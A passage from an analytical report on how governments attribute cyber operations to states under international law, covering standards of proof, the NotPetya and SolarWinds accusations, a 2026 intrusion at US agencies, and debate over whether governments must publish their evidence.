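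The legal position changes when a government wants to do something that would normally be unlawful. A countermeasure is lawful only against a state that actually committed an earlier unlawful act, and force in self-defence is lawful only against the source of an armed attack. A government that takes either step must be able to justify its accusation if the case reaches a court.

### What states have accepted

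In 2015 a UN group of government experts wrote that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". It added that signs that an operation came from a state's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A second group repeated both points in 2021. Neither group explained what counts as substantiation, and "should" means the expectation is voluntary. Russia wants to make that expectation a binding rule. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members adopted a final report that created a permanent forum for further talks but set no standard of proof. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues found that national practice was still unsettled.

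*Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests how governments might meet the expectation. They should state their level of confidence, use several reliable sources, and talk to the other state before reacting. They should resort to countermeasures or retorsion only if talking fails. Kastelic would prioritize technical forensic evidence and use circumstantial evidence to supplement it. That ranking is doubtful, because the planted clues in Olympic Destroyer were forensic evidence.

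National positions are just as open-ended. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects many of them. Germany and Italy require a "sufficient level of confidence". New Zealand says a state must be "sufficiently confident", and that how much confidence is sufficient depends on the facts. Estonia asks for what is reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the technical difficulty of tracing hackers does not justify a lower standard.

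The US position dates from a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser. He said that states must act reasonably when they gather information and draw conclusions from it, but that they need not reveal their evidence before acting. Many other governments agree that the law does not require disclosure, although Eichensehr has proposed that it should.

The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by international legal experts, uses a similar test. A state considering a response to an unlawful cyber operation must act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. Relevant factors include how reliable, direct and specific the information is, how much of it there is, and how important the right at stake is. The manual also says that a more serious breach calls for greater confidence in the evidence.

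This test would rule out a careless accusation, such as one based only on the location of a server. It would not settle a close case, because two governments could both act reasonably and still reach different conclusions about Norland from the same file on Grey Heron.

### Matching the proof to the response

Several lawyers have tried to define the standard more exactly by tying it to what the victim intends to do in response. In a 2022 paper summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, Jeremy K. Davis proposes that a government should need a preponderance of the evidence before taking countermeasures, and clear and convincing evidence before using force in self-defence.

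The argument for a scale of this kind is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Countermeasures must be non-forcible, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, so a government that has blamed the wrong state can undo much of the harm, but it cannot undo an air strike. Chen and colleagues describe a sliding scale as the prevailing view, and the Dutch government has said that the proof it needs will depend on how serious the act and the intended countermeasures are.

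Davis also wants to remove an oddity in the present law, which is more forgiving of mistakes when a government uses military force than when it takes a less destructive countermeasure. A government that takes a countermeasure against the wrong state has itself acted unlawfully, however careful it was. But if it uses military force because it reasonably but mistakenly believes it is defending itself, the law may excuse it.

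In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, State A attacks State B's power grid and plants evidence that points to State C. B's own intelligence seems to confirm that C was responsible, so B knocks out C's grid in return. B is responsible for the harm to C, because an honest mistake is no defence. A is responsible for its attack on B but not for B's retaliation, and tricking B was not in itself a breach of international law, so C has a claim only against B.

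A government meets the requirement to target the responsible state if it turns out to be right, even if it was only 51 per cent sure, and fails to meet it if it turns out to be wrong, even if it was 99 per cent sure. The requirement therefore works differently from any standard of proof, although Davis describes it as holding states, in essence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the current rule, the accuser is liable for an error. If meeting a lower standard excused the error, as Davis's proposal seems to imply, the innocent state would have to bear the damage.

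The excuse for self-defence is also less secure than the comparison suggests. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ asked whether the United States had proved that Iran was responsible for the mine, rather than whether American commanders had reasonably believed it. According to CCDCOE, a majority of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts, but not all of them, held the strict view of countermeasures.

A preponderance of the evidence is a low standard. In the earlier calculation, analysts who had only one independent clue, a code match, put the chance that Norland was responsible at about 56 per cent. Courts don't convert these standards into percentages, but 56 per cent is more likely than not, so that single match could be enough to justify countermeasures. Governments that regularly acted on evidence this weak would target the wrong state in more than four cases out of ten.

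Mikanagi and Mačák see problems with both standards. They cite the legal scholar Marco Roscini's warning that a preponderance test would encourage weak or deliberately false claims. The test would also treat an accusation of lawbreaking much like a border dispute. But clear and convincing evidence may be impossible to obtain when the accused state refuses to cooperate. CCDCOE thinks international case law tends towards the stricter standard even for countermeasures, so Davis's proposal would probably lower the standard of proof.

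At its upper end, Davis's scale calls for "clear and convincing" evidence, a phrase the 2018 American guide to attribution used to define moderate confidence. Taken literally, Davis's standard would let a government go to war over a finding in which its own intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence.

A scale that ties the required certainty to the response also sets no level for a government that only makes an announcement. The ICJ's approach ties it to the gravity of the accusation instead, which would at least cover a statement that accuses Norland of something very serious but threatens nothing. The European and Chinese legal teams in Chen and colleagues could not agree that any threshold applies outside a court. The European lawyers think a state acts at its own risk. The Chinese lawyers think it must meet some minimum standard before responding with countermeasures or force,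 but doubt that anyone can define that standard clearly.

### Espionage and stolen data

These standards matter least when the operation is spying. A state can take countermeasures only if the other state has broken international law, and states disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network to copy data violates it.

States disagree about whether a cyber intrusion alone can violate sovereignty. Britain says it cannot, because it regards sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and not as a rule in itself. The United States leans the same way. In 2020 Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves "virtual intrusion into foreign territory". France holds that any unauthorised penetration of French systems may breach its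 sovereignty. The Netherlands, Finland and New Zealand are among the states that also treat sovereignty as a rule. Eichensehr notes that these states have not made clear exactly what the rule forbids, and most countries had not taken a position when she wrote in 2021.

Self-defence is not a realistic alternative, because it requires an armed attack. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* cites the *Tallinn Manual*'s view that cyber intelligence gathering and cyber theft fall short of one.

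Suppose the victim's government breaks into Norland's servers and deletes the stolen files. On the British view, neither the theft nor the deletion is necessarily unlawful, so the government might not have to attribute the theft to anyone before acting. On the French view, both may be unlawful, and the government could justify the deletion only as a countermeasure, which would require it to be right that Norland was responsible. Eichensehr uses the example of an operation to shut down a network of hijacked computers to make the same point, that states that disagree about what is unlawful will also disagree about when a victim must attribute an operation.

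The argument depends on the intrusion itself, so in principle it applies equally whether the data taken are personnel files, engine designs or model weights. States have made some political commitments about particular kinds of data. In 2015 the G20 leaders agreed that no country should steal trade secrets through hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. This commitment is not legally binding, and a state that wanted the data for its armed forces could say the commitment did not apply.

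A government that considers espionage lawful therefore gives up countermeasures against data theft, but it avoids the legal risk of blaming the wrong state. It can still use retorsion and bring criminal charges, because countries outlaw spying under their own laws. The UN experts' request for substantiation may not apply either, since they wrote about accusations of "wrongful acts". No rule requires governments to substantiate their claims, though Kastelic recommends that they do so whether or not the operation broke international law.

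## How sure governments said they were about NotPetya and SolarWinds

No rule sets how sure governments must be before they blame a state, so they choose how to describe their certainty in each accusation. The United States and its allies blamed Russia for both NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017, and SolarWinds, a spying operation that became public in 2020, but they described their certainty very differently in the two cases. SolarWinds is the closer precedent for a theft of model weights because the intruders copied information and tried to stay hidden.

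### The NotPetya attack

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, malware began locking computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies. It arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses use to send tax information to the government. *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020) describes how the attackers did this, according to a later US indictment. They had tampered with earlier updates in April, May and June. Those updates sent back the tax number of each organisation that installed them, which would have told the attackers whose computers they were in. The final update carried NotPetya, which stole passwords and spread through each victim's network, partly by using two NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

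NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin, but paying achieved nothing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why in a notice that WiredGov reprinted as *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). The demand sent every victim to the same Bitcoin wallet without an identifying number, so the attackers could not tell whose data to unlock, and the malware had no way of unlocking it anyway. Any laboratory with a sample could check this evidence, which showed that the attackers wanted to cause damage but did not identify them.

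NotPetya spread to foreign companies with offices in Ukraine through their own internal networks. It reached about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and that the security company ESET estimated Ukraine suffered 80 per cent of the damage. Fry and Rebo put losses at about $400 million for FedEx and more than $500 million for a large American drug maker. A hospital group in Pennsylvania could not use its cardiology and radiology systems for over a week.

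Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days of the attack. *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017), a Reuters report published by Fortune, says the SBU, Ukraine's security service, linked the attack to hackers who had hit the country's financial and energy systems in December 2016. The SBU concluded that this link "testifies to the involvement" of Russia's special services. It also said that in May and June it had seized equipment Russian agents were using for cyberattacks.

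ESET had published similar findings the day before, blaming a group it called TeleBots. The SBU went further by linking TeleBots to the Russian state. The two findings may not have been independent, since the SBU said its data came partly from international antivirus companies.

Some researchers doubted that Russia was responsible because NotPetya had also hit large Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. ESET thought the attackers had aimed at businesses in Ukraine and underestimated how far the malware would spread. That explanation is plausible, so the damage inside Russia was poor evidence for or against Russian responsibility.

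### The statements of February 2018

Britain and the United States waited until 15 February 2018 to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. They may have been sure well before that. In January 2018, the *Washington Post* reported that in November 2017 the CIA had concluded with high confidence that Russia's GRU had created NotPetya.

The UK Foreign Office's statement, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, came first. It separated a technical judgement about the Russian military from a political judgement about the Russian government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed that the military was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers then blamed the Kremlin, "given the high confidence assessment and the broader context". The statement is unusually clear about who made each judgement, but it does not explain what the broader context was.

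A few hours later the White House said in a four-sentence statement that "the Russian military launched the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The statement gave no confidence level and did not mention any agency's assessment. This unqualified wording could equally reflect greater certainty than Britain's or a different drafting style.

Neither government published evidence that tied the malware to the Russian military. The NCSC's notice, as reprinted by WiredGov, described how NotPetya worked and mentioned "several indicators" of careful planning and technical skill. It did not list the indicators, and planning and skill would point to a capable attacker rather than to Russia in particular. Readers had other grounds for believing the accusation, because many private security experts had already published the same conclusion (Insurance Journal, 2018).

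Other governments also assigned blame, but their wording differed. Australia blamed "Russian state sponsored actors" and said it had relied on its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with Washington and London. Canada's signals intelligence agency blamed "actors in Russia" for developing the malware. A count of allies that joined in would include both countries, even though the Canadian statement did not say that the actors worked for the state.

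According to The Washington Times (2018), President Vladimir Putin's office replied that Russia "categorically denies the allegations". The Kremlin again pointed out that Russian businesses were among the victims.

The Council on Foreign Relations observed that only the American statement threatened "international consequences". Asked what that meant, an official told reporters, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). A month later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the GRU and others, citing both NotPetya and interference in the 2016 American election.

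In October 2018, the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* said the NCSC had high confidence that the GRU was almost certainly responsible for NotPetya. It also said Britain had attributed the attack to the GRU in February, but the February statement named only "the Russian military". The two statements are consistent, since the GRU is part of the military, but the October claim was narrower and came with no more evidence.

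### What the indictment added

The October 2020 indictment that covered Olympic Destroyer also charged the six GRU officers over NotPetya. They belonged to Unit 74455, which security companies call Sandworm or TeleBots. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* said that four of them had developed parts of NotPetya: Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin. Fry and Rebo add that Andrienko and Pliskin allegedly celebrated after the attack.

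These names mattered for Russia's legal responsibility as well as for the criminal case. Military officers act for a state organ, so if the allegations are true, the attack was legally Russia's act. Mikanagi and Mačák could not find such a simple link between Park Jin Hyok, the North Korean programmer, and the North Korean state.

The indictment also connected NotPetya to attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the 2017 French election and the 2018 Winter Olympics, which gave researchers more places to look for contradictions. The Justice Department thanked authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain for their help, along with Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. The department therefore had more sources than the malware alone, though the list does not show who contributed what on NotPetya.

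An indictment is only an accusation. A grand jury hears only the prosecution and needs only probable cause, and the U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the officers were presumed innocent. They were unlikely ever to stand trial, since Russia does not extradite its citizens. The charges also came 32 months after the White House statement, too late to help anyone judge that statement when it mattered. The precise allegation about the celebration suggests that investigators had very good access to the unit, but readers still had to take it on trust.

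### The insurers' war exclusions

The public attribution created an unexpected problem for two of the victims. Mondelez, the American food company, said NotPetya had disabled 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich. Zurich refused to pay, citing the policy's exclusion for damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018. The companies settled in October 2022 on undisclosed terms, so no judge or jury ruled on whether Russia was responsible.

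Merck, the drug company, put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its insurers cited a similar exclusion, and in December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled against them, finding that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on civilian companies through accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

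Neither case required a court to decide who carried out the attack. If the Merck judges had read the exclusion more broadly, the insurers would probably have had to prove Russia's role, because an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. The official statements of February 2018 contained little that would have helped them. The litigation was about what "warlike" means, though some people misread it as a judicial rejection or confirmation of the attribution.

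### SolarWinds: who was exposed and who was compromised

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. In late 2020 the security company FireEye noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account to pass its login checks. On 8 December FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences. Five days later it reported that they had got in through a back door they had hidden in Orion updates, which SolarWinds had distributed to its customers that spring.

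SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the tainted updates, which exposed them to intrusion. The back door in the updates sent the intruders information from each network, and they chose which networks to explore further. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, by then a deputy national security adviser, said that investigators had found nine federal agencies and about 100 companies compromised. Fewer than 1% of the exposed customers were therefore known to have suffered a deeper intrusion.

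Even evidence of a deeper intrusion does not show what the intruders stole. Microsoft said at the end of December that the intruders had viewed some of its source code, and reported in February that they had downloaded a small part of the code for three of its products. A company that held model weights might likewise have to find a back door, then work out whether anyone had used it, and then which files they had taken. At each stage, it could easily overstate the loss by reporting the previous stage's figure.

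### From "likely Russian" to "high confidence"

FireEye said a state was behind the operation but did not say which, and gave the group a neutral label, UNC2452. American politicians were less careful. On 18 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said in an interview that it was "pretty clearly" the Russians. The next day President Trump wrote on Twitter, without offering evidence, that the media were afraid to discuss the possibility that "it may be China (it may!)". The Associated Press reported that White House officials had prepared a statement calling Russia the main actor but were told to hold it back.

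In a joint statement on 5 January 2021, the FBI, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that a skilled intrusion group, "likely Russian in origin", was responsible for "most or all" of the compromises, and that the aim seemed to be gathering intelligence. "Likely" allowed for the possibility that the group came from another country, and "most or all" for the possibility of a second intruder. "Russian in origin" stopped short of accusing the Russian government, although few readers will have suspected anyone else.

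The second hedge turned out to be sensible, because a government that had blamed Russia for every break-in involving SolarWinds might have had to correct itself. In February Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had exploited a different flaw in SolarWinds software around the same time as the main operation. That was a separate operation, so it does not support Trump's suggestion about the main one.

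On 15 April 2021 the Biden administration formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as the perpetrator of the SolarWinds operation and said US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the attribution. The United States expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds directly. It also sanctioned six technology companies for supporting Russia's intelligence services. These measures also responded to election interference and other conduct, so it is impossible to say how much of the penalty was for SolarWinds.

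Only part of what changed between January and April is known. Investigators had three more months to work, and President Biden ordered an intelligence review of the operation in his first days in office. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that his company had found "substantial evidence" pointing to the Russian foreign intelligence agency and none pointing elsewhere. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the committee only that the behaviour was most consistent with Russia.

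The new administration was also more willing to accuse Russia. Pompeo's remark and the withheld draft suggest that some officials had been fairly sure in December. The government never published the evidence behind its agencies' move from "likely" to "high confidence", so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from new information and how much from new leadership.

There is some reason to think that secret intelligence played a large part. The public technical evidence did not clearly show which Russian agency was involved. In January 2021 Kaspersky found that the SolarWinds back door shared unusual features with Kazuar, a tool that other researchers had tied to Turla, a group Western governments link to the FSB rather than the SVR. Kaspersky warned that the resemblance could have several explanations, including shared developers or a false flag. FireEye's successor, Mandiant,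 did not publicly conclude that UNC2452 was the SVR's group, Cozy Bear, until April 2022, a year after the government did. Either the government had sources that Mandiant lacked, or it accepted weaker evidence.

Russia denied responsibility for SolarWinds. Its embassy in Washington said in December 2020 that Russia did not conduct offensive operations in cyberspace, and the Kremlin's spokesman called the accusations groundless. In May 2021 the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that he was flattered by the accusation but could not claim credit for other people's achievements. Russia would presumably have denied the operation whether or not it was responsible, and neither the US nor the Russian government has given outsiders the means to determine whether it was.

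### Comparing the two accusations

| | NotPetya | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Almost eight months from the attack | Three weeks from discovery to a hedged statement, four months to a formal accusation |
| **US wording** | Flat assertion | "Likely Russian in origin", then "high confidence" |
| **UK wording** | "Almost certainly" | "Highly likely" |
| **Accused** | The Russian military, later six GRU officers | The SVR |
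| **Allies** | Several governments blamed Russia in their own words | Britain gave its own assessment, and the EU expressed solidarity |
| **Official evidence** | How the malware worked, later detailed but unproven charges | Malware analysis and software flaws, but little to tie the operation to the SVR |
| **US response** | Sanctions a month later, indictment in 2020 | Sanctions and expulsions the same day |

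The NCSC said Russia was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya and "highly likely" to be responsible for SolarWinds. On the standard scale for British intelligence analysts, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95 per cent and "highly likely" means about 80 to 90 per cent. If the NCSC was using this scale, it was less sure about SolarWinds than about NotPetya, even though the American agencies had reached their top confidence level on SolarWinds. The two governments may have had different evidence, or they may have agreed, since likelihood and confidence are different measures.

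In both cases, the strength of the wording was a poor guide to how much evidence the statements contained. The White House's unqualified statement on NotPetya contained the least. The January 2021 joint statement on SolarWinds was much more cautious, but it also gave no evidence for the Russian link. This fits Rupp and Paulus's finding that governments only occasionally mention technical evidence in their attributions, although they have done so slightly more often over time.

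A long delay did not necessarily mean that analysts were still unsure. If the report about the CIA is right, the agency had reached its conclusion three months before the NotPetya statements. Governments may have used that time to coordinate with allies or to decide how to respond. In the early, hedged statement on SolarWinds, the agencies told the public what they thought without committing to a final view, so they could be more definite later without retracting anything.

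The SolarWinds accusation was harder to check than the NotPetya one because the operation was espionage. NotPetya's effects were visible on thousands of screens, and researchers could study its code and count the victims. The SolarWinds intruders left far fewer traces in most of the networks they could have entered, and a few companies and agencies held some of the best evidence in private records. A theft of model weights would probably be more like SolarWinds, with perhaps a single victim.

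The American response to SolarWinds also suited an act that many states consider lawful. The White House justified it by citing the operation's scale and the burden it placed on private companies, and did not claim that spying itself broke international law. Expulsions and financial sanctions are generally retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, so the strict rule on countermeasures did not apply. The United States could respond to a theft of AI model weights in the same way.

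### The November 2026 intrusions

By the evening of 4 December 2026, the US government had not publicly blamed a state for the recent intrusions at the CIA and other agencies. Unnamed officials had come closest to doing so. The *New York Times* reported that day that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible", as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reported that officials had become "more confident" of this, but that neither the affected agencies nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed who was responsible.

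The intruders got into an unclassified system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to analyse public information. Officials also suspected China-linked hackers of breaking into the FBI's national crime database and the Agriculture Department. They had been much less sure ten days earlier, when a *New York Times* article of 24 November, republished by The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), reported that investigators did not know who had attacked the CIA's system. Two people familiar with the matter said some early signs suggested China, including the use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer.

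On its own, the use of Artex is weak evidence of who was responsible. The tool uses AI agents to automate much of an attack, and anyone could download it from July. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the developer removed the public code in October but that, according to the FBI, copies and modified versions still circulate. The developer being Chinese does not show that the attacker is, just as the use of leaked NSA tools in NotPetya did not show that the attackers were American.

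Reports about who uses Artex are more informative. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a China-connected group had used it against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. Microsoft said in November that Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government ties to China, was using it too. But IANS notes that Microsoft also found criminal groups using Artex, so its use raises suspicion of China only modestly. The security company SpyCloud examined a server that the hackers appear to have rented, which may offer a better lead.

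CISA was more guarded than the unnamed officials. In its alert of 30 November, it said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools such as Artex at federal agencies and elsewhere, but named no victims or country. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, responded to the *New York Times* by condemning "disinformation for political purposes" and the use of cybersecurity to smear China.

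The unnamed officials' "most likely" sounds close to the "likely" in the earlier statement of January 2021. But four named agencies issued that statement and would have had to correct it publicly if it had been wrong, whereas unnamed officials can drop a mistaken accusation without anyone having to withdraw it.

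## Whether a government must publish its evidence

The officials who told the *New York Times* that China was most likely behind the CIA intrusion gave readers no evidence to test. International law did not require any, and would not have even if the government had made the accusation openly. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) argues that international law should require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyber operation to release enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. They might repeat the government's analysis using the published evidence, or combine that evidence with their own information.

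### The case for cross-checking

The argument has three premises: governments can accuse the wrong state, false accusations do harm, and outsiders who see enough evidence can detect them.

Governments can be wrong about who is responsible. Olympic Destroyer carried a forged North Korean signature, and Turla worked through Iranian servers. A government might also lie. Nobody knows how often either happens, partly because outsiders are least likely to catch errors in accusations made without evidence.

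To show the harm of withholding evidence, Eichensehr imagines a blackout in a city in State A, which blames State B without publishing evidence. The accusation is false, but State B cannot refute it because it has no published evidence to challenge. State A then argues that states treat power grids as legitimate targets, and uses this to justify attacks of its own. Customary law develops from what states do, so false reports of their conduct could distort it.

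The point about customary law is probably the weakest part of the argument. Customary law depends on what states believe the law allows as well as on what they do, and a state that denies causing a blackout is hardly claiming a right to cause one. The more ordinary harms of a false accusation are more plausible: it can lead to penalties against an innocent country or start a crisis, and it leaves the real culprit free to continue.

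Accusations without published evidence also tend to persuade only the accuser's allies. In February 2020, when the United States, Britain and others blamed Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia, the Czech foreign ministry condemned the attacks too. It said it did not have "the primary forensic evidence" but had no reason to doubt its allies' assessment. A country outside the alliance would have had less reason to trust that assessment.

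Outsiders have been able to check some attributions. After the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russian groups for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, three other companies examined malware samples and server addresses and agreed with CrowdStrike. Eichensehr treats a 2013 report on the group APT1 by the security company Mandiant as a model. Mandiant identified the group as a Chinese army unit, explained its reasoning, and added technical appendices that other analysts could use.

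In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four GRU men in The Hague with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in their car, next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). That October, the Dutch government made cross-checking even easier by publishing the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport. The investigative website Bellingcat then found that one of the men and about 300 other people had registered cars at the address of a GRU unit.

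Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, argues that third parties can spot gaps in published evidence and so improve its quality. Kaspersky has an interest in saying so, because its business includes this kind of analysis and governments often blame Russia for cyber operations.

These examples only partly support the premise. The companies that checked CrowdStrike's work were mainly testing the link between an intrusion and a known group. The Dutch evidence linked the operation to the Russian state because the officers had travelled to the Netherlands, which most hackers don't need to do. In the Norland case, a security company could compare the malware with its own collection, but it could not check an agent's report that the military had ordered the theft. The victim would hold most of the other evidence.

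Analysts' use of AI may make cross-checking harder. Chen and colleagues point out that AI tools can sort and connect large amounts of data, but their results may be difficult to explain or verify. A government that relied on such a tool would have to show both the tool's output and why it was right.

### How much would be enough

The proposed rule would set the same minimum for evidence however the victim responds. A government that only wanted to embarrass Norland would have to meet it, and one planning a more serious response might need to show more. Eichensehr compares the minimum to a "verifiable preponderance" of the evidence, which means enough evidence to make the accusation more likely than not, in a form that others can check.

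The rule would also apply to spying by computer, even when the spying breaks no international law, but governments could still expel ordinary spies without explanation. It would not cover a warning that blamed "a state" without naming one, or criminal charges against a hacker that did not mention the government behind the operation. Prosecutors could therefore still act when the evidence about the state was too weak or too secret to publish.

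A government may claim much more confidence than its public evidence supports. In the earlier calculation, a single code match made Norland's responsibility about 56 per cent likely. A government could publish that match, arguably satisfy the rule, and announce "high confidence" based on secret intercepts. Outsiders would then appear to have tested the whole accusation, when they had tested only the weakest evidence for it.

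Requiring governments to publish their evidence would also prevent some true accusations. If the only good evidence against Norland came from one agent, the victim's government would have to keep quiet however much it trusted the agent. Eichensehr accepts this drawback, preferring fewer but more credible attributions. Countries with less capable cyber agencies would find the standard harder to meet.

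Western governments already publish some evidence quite often, but a government can drop a policy of publishing whenever it becomes inconvenient. If publishing were a legal duty, abandoning it would be harder to explain. Such a duty would also be unusually easy to monitor, because anyone can see whether an accusation came with evidence. With most proposed rules for cyberspace, nobody can see who is breaking them.

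### Why governments resist

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have all denied that governments have a legal duty to publish their evidence. In his 2016 speech, Brian Egan said a government might face political pressure to reveal its evidence, or might reveal it to persuade other states to join in a condemnation, but he called this a "policy choice". Wright (2018), speaking as Britain's attorney general in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, said a state had no legal obligation "to publicly disclose the underlying information". The UK Government later wrote that there is "no general legal obligation" to do so, and that whether to attribute publicly at all is a matter of policy.

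France and the Netherlands took the same view in 2019. The French defence ministry added that publishing evidence helps make an attribution legitimate. The Dutch government said that a state that took countermeasures might later have to justify them with evidence, for example before the International Court of Justice.

Eichensehr agrees that these governments describe the present law correctly, at least for operations less serious than an armed attack, but objects that their statements stop a better rule from developing. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it out of a sense of legal duty, and these governments have said in advance that they publish evidence for other reasons.

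The four governments have not explained in detail why they oppose a duty to publish evidence. The most obvious reason is the need to protect intelligence sources and methods, which the FBI cited when it withheld some of its evidence about the Sony attack. Even a vague disclosure may have ruined the Dutch operation against Cozy Bear, according to *De Volkskrant*'s sources. American officials had told journalists about help from a "Western ally" without naming the country, and by January 2018 Dutch intelligence no longer seemed to have access to the group's network.

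Eichensehr replies that detailed US indictments show that governments can often present evidence without giving away secrets, and that they can also use evidence from private companies. This is true of the cases that governments chose to publish, but publishing presumably carried the least risk in those cases, so they are weaker evidence about the cases that governments kept to themselves.

Disclosure can also teach attackers how to hide. From Kaspersky's account of the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, future forgers could learn to check that the header matches the rest of the program. When a list of a group's servers is published, the group learns which ones to abandon, and investigators who were secretly watching those servers lose track of the group.

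This objection is stronger for some kinds of evidence than others. Network owners need server addresses and malware signatures to protect themselves, so agencies often publish them anyway. Explaining how an analyst recognised a group's habits is harder to justify, because the group can change those habits and defenders may gain little from knowing them. But outsiders often need that explanation more than anything else to check the attribution.

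Refusing to set a standard also has a risk, because security companies publish long technical reports and the public may come to expect as much from governments. Eichensehr calls this a "cyber CSI effect", after the television series said to give jurors unrealistic expectations of forensic evidence.

### The Grizzly Steppe report

Publishing evidence from other sources protects secrets only if that evidence is good. On 29 December 2016, President Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions over Russia's interference in the American election. The same day, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a 13-page report on what they called Grizzly Steppe, the hacking of American political organisations and other targets by Russian intelligence services. The agencies said technical indicators supported the attribution to Russia, and released a list of 876 internet addresses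 and a signature for detecting one piece of malware.

The indicators gave little support to the claim. Micah Lee, a journalist at The Intercept, found that 367 of the addresses, or 42 per cent, were or had been exit points for Tor, a network that anyone can use to hide their location. The security company Wordfence identified the malware as an old version of a tool that anyone could download from a website whose authors said they were Ukrainian. Robert M. Lee, a former US Air Force cyber officer, criticised the report for mixing the names of hacking groups with those of malware and techniques, and for not explaining which indicators came from which source.

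In terms of the earlier calculation, an address that appears in all sorts of break-ins has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so listing hundreds of them hardly changes the odds that Russia was responsible.

The list also caused a false alarm. Burlington Electric, a power company in Vermont, checked its computers against the indicators and found that one of its laptops had connected to a listed address. On 30 December the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid. The laptop was not connected to the grid, and officials later told the newspaper that an employee had been checking a Yahoo email account.

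Other evidence nevertheless strongly supported the accusation against Russia. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers over the election hacking, and described their roles and many of their individual actions. Someone who read only the 2016 report could reasonably have concluded that the government had very little evidence. Publishing the report did at least let outsiders discover how weak the evidence in it was. Homeland Security released a fuller technical analysis in February 2017.

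### Newer national positions

More governments have since said how they think international law applies to cyber operations, without accepting a duty to disclose evidence. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for CCDCOE, the Tallinn cyber defence centre. They found that 17 of NATO's 32 members had published national positions, and that ten more were covered only by a joint EU declaration of November 2024. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. According to the survey, the allies share the view that international law does not oblige a state to disclose its evidence, although several think transparency helps cooperation.

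The agreement extends beyond NATO. In December 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that no country with a published national position had said the law requires disclosure. Governments may still choose to publish, and Germany has said that explaining an accusation can make other states more willing to accept it.

The African Union's 2024 position, which CCDCOE's *State responsibility* quotes, puts the burden of substantiating a claim on the state that makes it. That is more demanding than the American or British view, but it does not require the state to do so publicly. A government might argue that it had met the burden by showing its evidence privately to the accused state.

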